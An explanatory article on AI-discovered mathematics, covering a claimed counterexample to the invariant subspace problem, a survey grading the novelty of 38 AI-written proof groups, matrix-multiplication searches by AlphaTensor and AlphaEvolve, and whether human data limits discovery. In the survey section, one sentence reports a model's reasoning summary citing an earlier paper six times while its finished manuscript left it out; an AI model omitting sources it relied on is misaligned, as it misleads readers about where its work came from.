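On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a linear rule that moves the points of a space, and a subspace is invariant if the rule never moves a point out of it. For example, a rotation about a vertical axis leaves both the axis and the horizontal plane through the centre invariant. In a finite-dimensional complex space of at least two dimensions, every operator has an invariant subspace besides the zero point and the whole space. The problem is whether the same holds for every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional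 Hilbert space, where lengths and angles behave much as they do in ordinary geometry.

Claude's counterexample shows that some operators on Hilbert spaces have no invariant subspaces. Earlier human work had given evidence for both answers. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Aronszajn and Smith proved in 1954 that one important class of operators always has invariant subspaces, and Lomonosov extended this in 1973. In the 1980s, Enflo and Read built operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself ran the new proof through three independent proof checkers and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces.

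The construction starts with operators on finite-dimensional blocks, each of which sends every vector to zero when applied enough times. It extends these to larger and larger blocks and takes the limit. Assuming that the limit has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.

Claude took an important part of this from another AI-made proof. In October, OpenAI had published an operator T with no hyperinvariant subspace, meaning a subspace preserved by every operator that commutes with T. This was easier than finding an operator with no invariant subspace, because every hyperinvariant subspace is invariant (T commutes with itself), but an invariant subspace need not be hyperinvariant.

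OpenAI's construction separates its blocks using projections that commute with T. A solution to the harder problem cannot have such a projection P, because the image of P would be an invariant subspace. If x is in the image, then Px = x, so Tx = TPx = PTx, and Tx is also in the image. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small perturbations. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude read the OpenAI construction on 5 November and had a proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then checked the argument and helped improve the writing.

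This new result came from changing a month-old construction in exactly the place that kept it from solving the harder problem. Mathematicians often make progress this way, although here the closest earlier work came from a machine. A model may be trained on a fixed body of human writing, but if it can read new papers, it also builds on other models' work. Its strategies can then move further from human ones with each paper, even if each step is small. People can still follow this result, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a self-contained explanation of it.

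### Thirty-eight results from one release

OpenAI's hyperinvariant-subspace result was part of a release of 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of these groups for new techniques as well as new theorems. An AI system read each proof, picked out up to about three of its main techniques, compared them with earlier work, and graded each as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear.

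Many of Xie's verdicts are mixed, and the survey doesn't total them. A rough count using only the first grade in each gives 20 new, 17 combinations and one incremental. Three examples show what the grades mean.

One proof concerns Thompson's group F, a collection of transformations of an interval. Mathematicians had long asked whether F is amenable, which roughly means that it has finite subsets that hardly change when its basic transformations act on them. The proof shows that if F were amenable, a certain function would leave some point almost unmoved. But Benyamini and Sternfeld constructed that function in 1983 to move every point by at least a fixed amount, so F is not amenable. Xie's survey calls this a new use of their theorem, which was over 40 years old, so the proof counts here as a new combination.

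Another proof shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always have different colours. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough by constructing a network of 1,581 points that needs five. OpenAI's proof shows that if a colouring with a given number of colours exists, so does one that is well behaved in a technical sense. The only finite network it needs is a well-known one with seven points. Xie's survey grades the transfer from arbitrary to well-behaved colourings as new.

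The third example has the best evidence of a new method, because its technique has already helped prove a second theorem. A technique that helps with only one theorem may be no more than a clever step. OpenAI proved a lower bound on the size of certain three-layer logical circuits, using a lemma that rewrites a restricted formula as a signed combination of simpler ones. Xie then combined this lemma with known techniques to obtain a bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers.

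The grades depend on how well the AI readers knew the literature. Xie lists several devices that closely resemble earlier work the manuscripts did not cite. In one case, a summary of the model's reasoning cited an earlier paper six times, but the finished manuscript left it out. Some devices graded as new may therefore have precedents that nobody has found yet. The survey found no new foundational theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that changed how mathematicians approach whole fields.

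Xie's count also has no human baseline. Most human proofs combine known methods too, and few introduce a foundational theory. To find out whether AI proofs are closer to existing mathematics than human proofs are, graders would have to assess equally prominent human results in the same way, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote each proof.

### Matrix multiplication with and without human text

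Researchers have used both kinds of system to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2×2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

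*Discovering Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a program that learned without any human text. AlphaTensor adapts AlphaZero to a single-player game. The starting position is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the matrix multiplication task. Each move subtracts a simple array corresponding to one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain, so a shorter game gives a faster algorithm. The program learned from its own games and from artificial examples that its designers made by adding random simple arrays together.

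AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025) uses language models trained on human text and code. The models propose changes to a program, a scoring system tests the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. For matrix multiplication, the models improved a program that searches numerically for algorithms, so the algorithm came from the numerical search rather than directly from the models.

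| Method for 4×4 grids | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | All ordinary numbers |
| Strassen's method, used twice | 49 | All ordinary numbers |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | Arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers |

Both systems broke records, so human text was not needed for discovery here and did not prevent it. The two numbers do not show which starting point was better, because the systems solved different versions of the task. AlphaTensor's moves also used only a few small whole numbers, while AlphaEvolve could use fractions and complex numbers. Both systems relied on the human insight that the search for algorithms can be turned into a search for simple arrays.

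People soon built on both discoveries. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced its record for 5×5 grids in the same 0-and-1 arithmetic from 96 multiplications to 95. In 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic found a 48-multiplication method for 4×4 grids that does not need complex numbers.

The largest advance since then came from a different approach. The number of steps needed to multiply two large n×n grids grows roughly as n to some power, and ω is the lowest power that any algorithm can approach. Repeatedly applying a 4×4 method that uses r multiplications gives a power of log₄ r, which is 2.807 for 49 multiplications and 2.792 for 48. Human mathematicians had already lowered the upper limit on ω to about 2.371 by other means. OpenAI's October release proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

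That proof uses a theory that Strassen developed to compare the difficulty of tasks such as matrix multiplication. It limits every quantity in the theory that could make matrix multiplication require a lot of computation, but it does not produce an algorithm anyone could run. Xie's survey rates the main inequality as new for this purpose but notes that the argument follows a template in a 2026 paper by Alman and Li. AlphaTensor could not have found this proof however long it trained, because its game contains only individual algorithms. Here, access to human mathematics gave the later system a larger set of strategies to choose from.

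### The "Era of Experience" argument

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect human data to limit discovery. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have already used most of the best human data, and that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond it. A system trained on the physics of 300 years ago, for example, would have reasoned in terms of Newton's mechanics, and could have learned where those ideas fail only by interacting with the world. They therefore want AI systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

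Silver and Sutton's argument allows systems to start from human data. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. The mathematics of 2026 fits this argument well. Models that started from human text found theorems that were not in any text, and a proof checker can supply the kind of reward Silver and Sutton recommend, since it accepts a valid proof whether or not a person finds it natural.

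The same results count against the stronger claim that starting from human data keeps a system within what people already know. They are less informative about methods. The Riemann proof and the invariant subspace counterexample relied heavily on existing tools, while the colouring proof and the circuit lemma seem to contain new ones. One would also expect reinforcement learning to produce new combinations, since it taught small models to combine practised steps into shortcuts absent from their training data.

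Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed enough about how it trained these models to show how much of their ability came from training on text and how much from training with rewards. A model that reads papers while it works, as Claude did with OpenAI's construction, can also get ideas from them rather than from training.

The cases are also a selected group. Companies announce the problems their models solve far more often than those they fail to solve, and Xie chose the 38 groups for their prominence. Problems that known tools can solve are also likely to be solved first, whether by people or AI. Early successes would therefore tend to use familiar methods even if the models had no preference for them, and problems that need a new theory would be over-represented among unreported failures.

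No comparable system trained without human text exists. AlphaZero could start from random play because the rules of chess define both the legal moves and the winner. A proof checker can also enforce the rules of logic, but the axioms do not determine which theorems are worth proving. Even the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis depends on a library of definitions that people wrote. A system without any human mathematics would first need a way to identify the zeta function as worth studying.

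Researchers could run a narrower comparison with and without human data by removing one body of work, such as everything on theta lifts, from a model's training text. They would then give the retrained model a problem that the original solved using that work. If the retrained model reinvented the missing method, the problem itself would be enough to explain the method's use. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the removed papers also contain much else that a number theorist needs to know.
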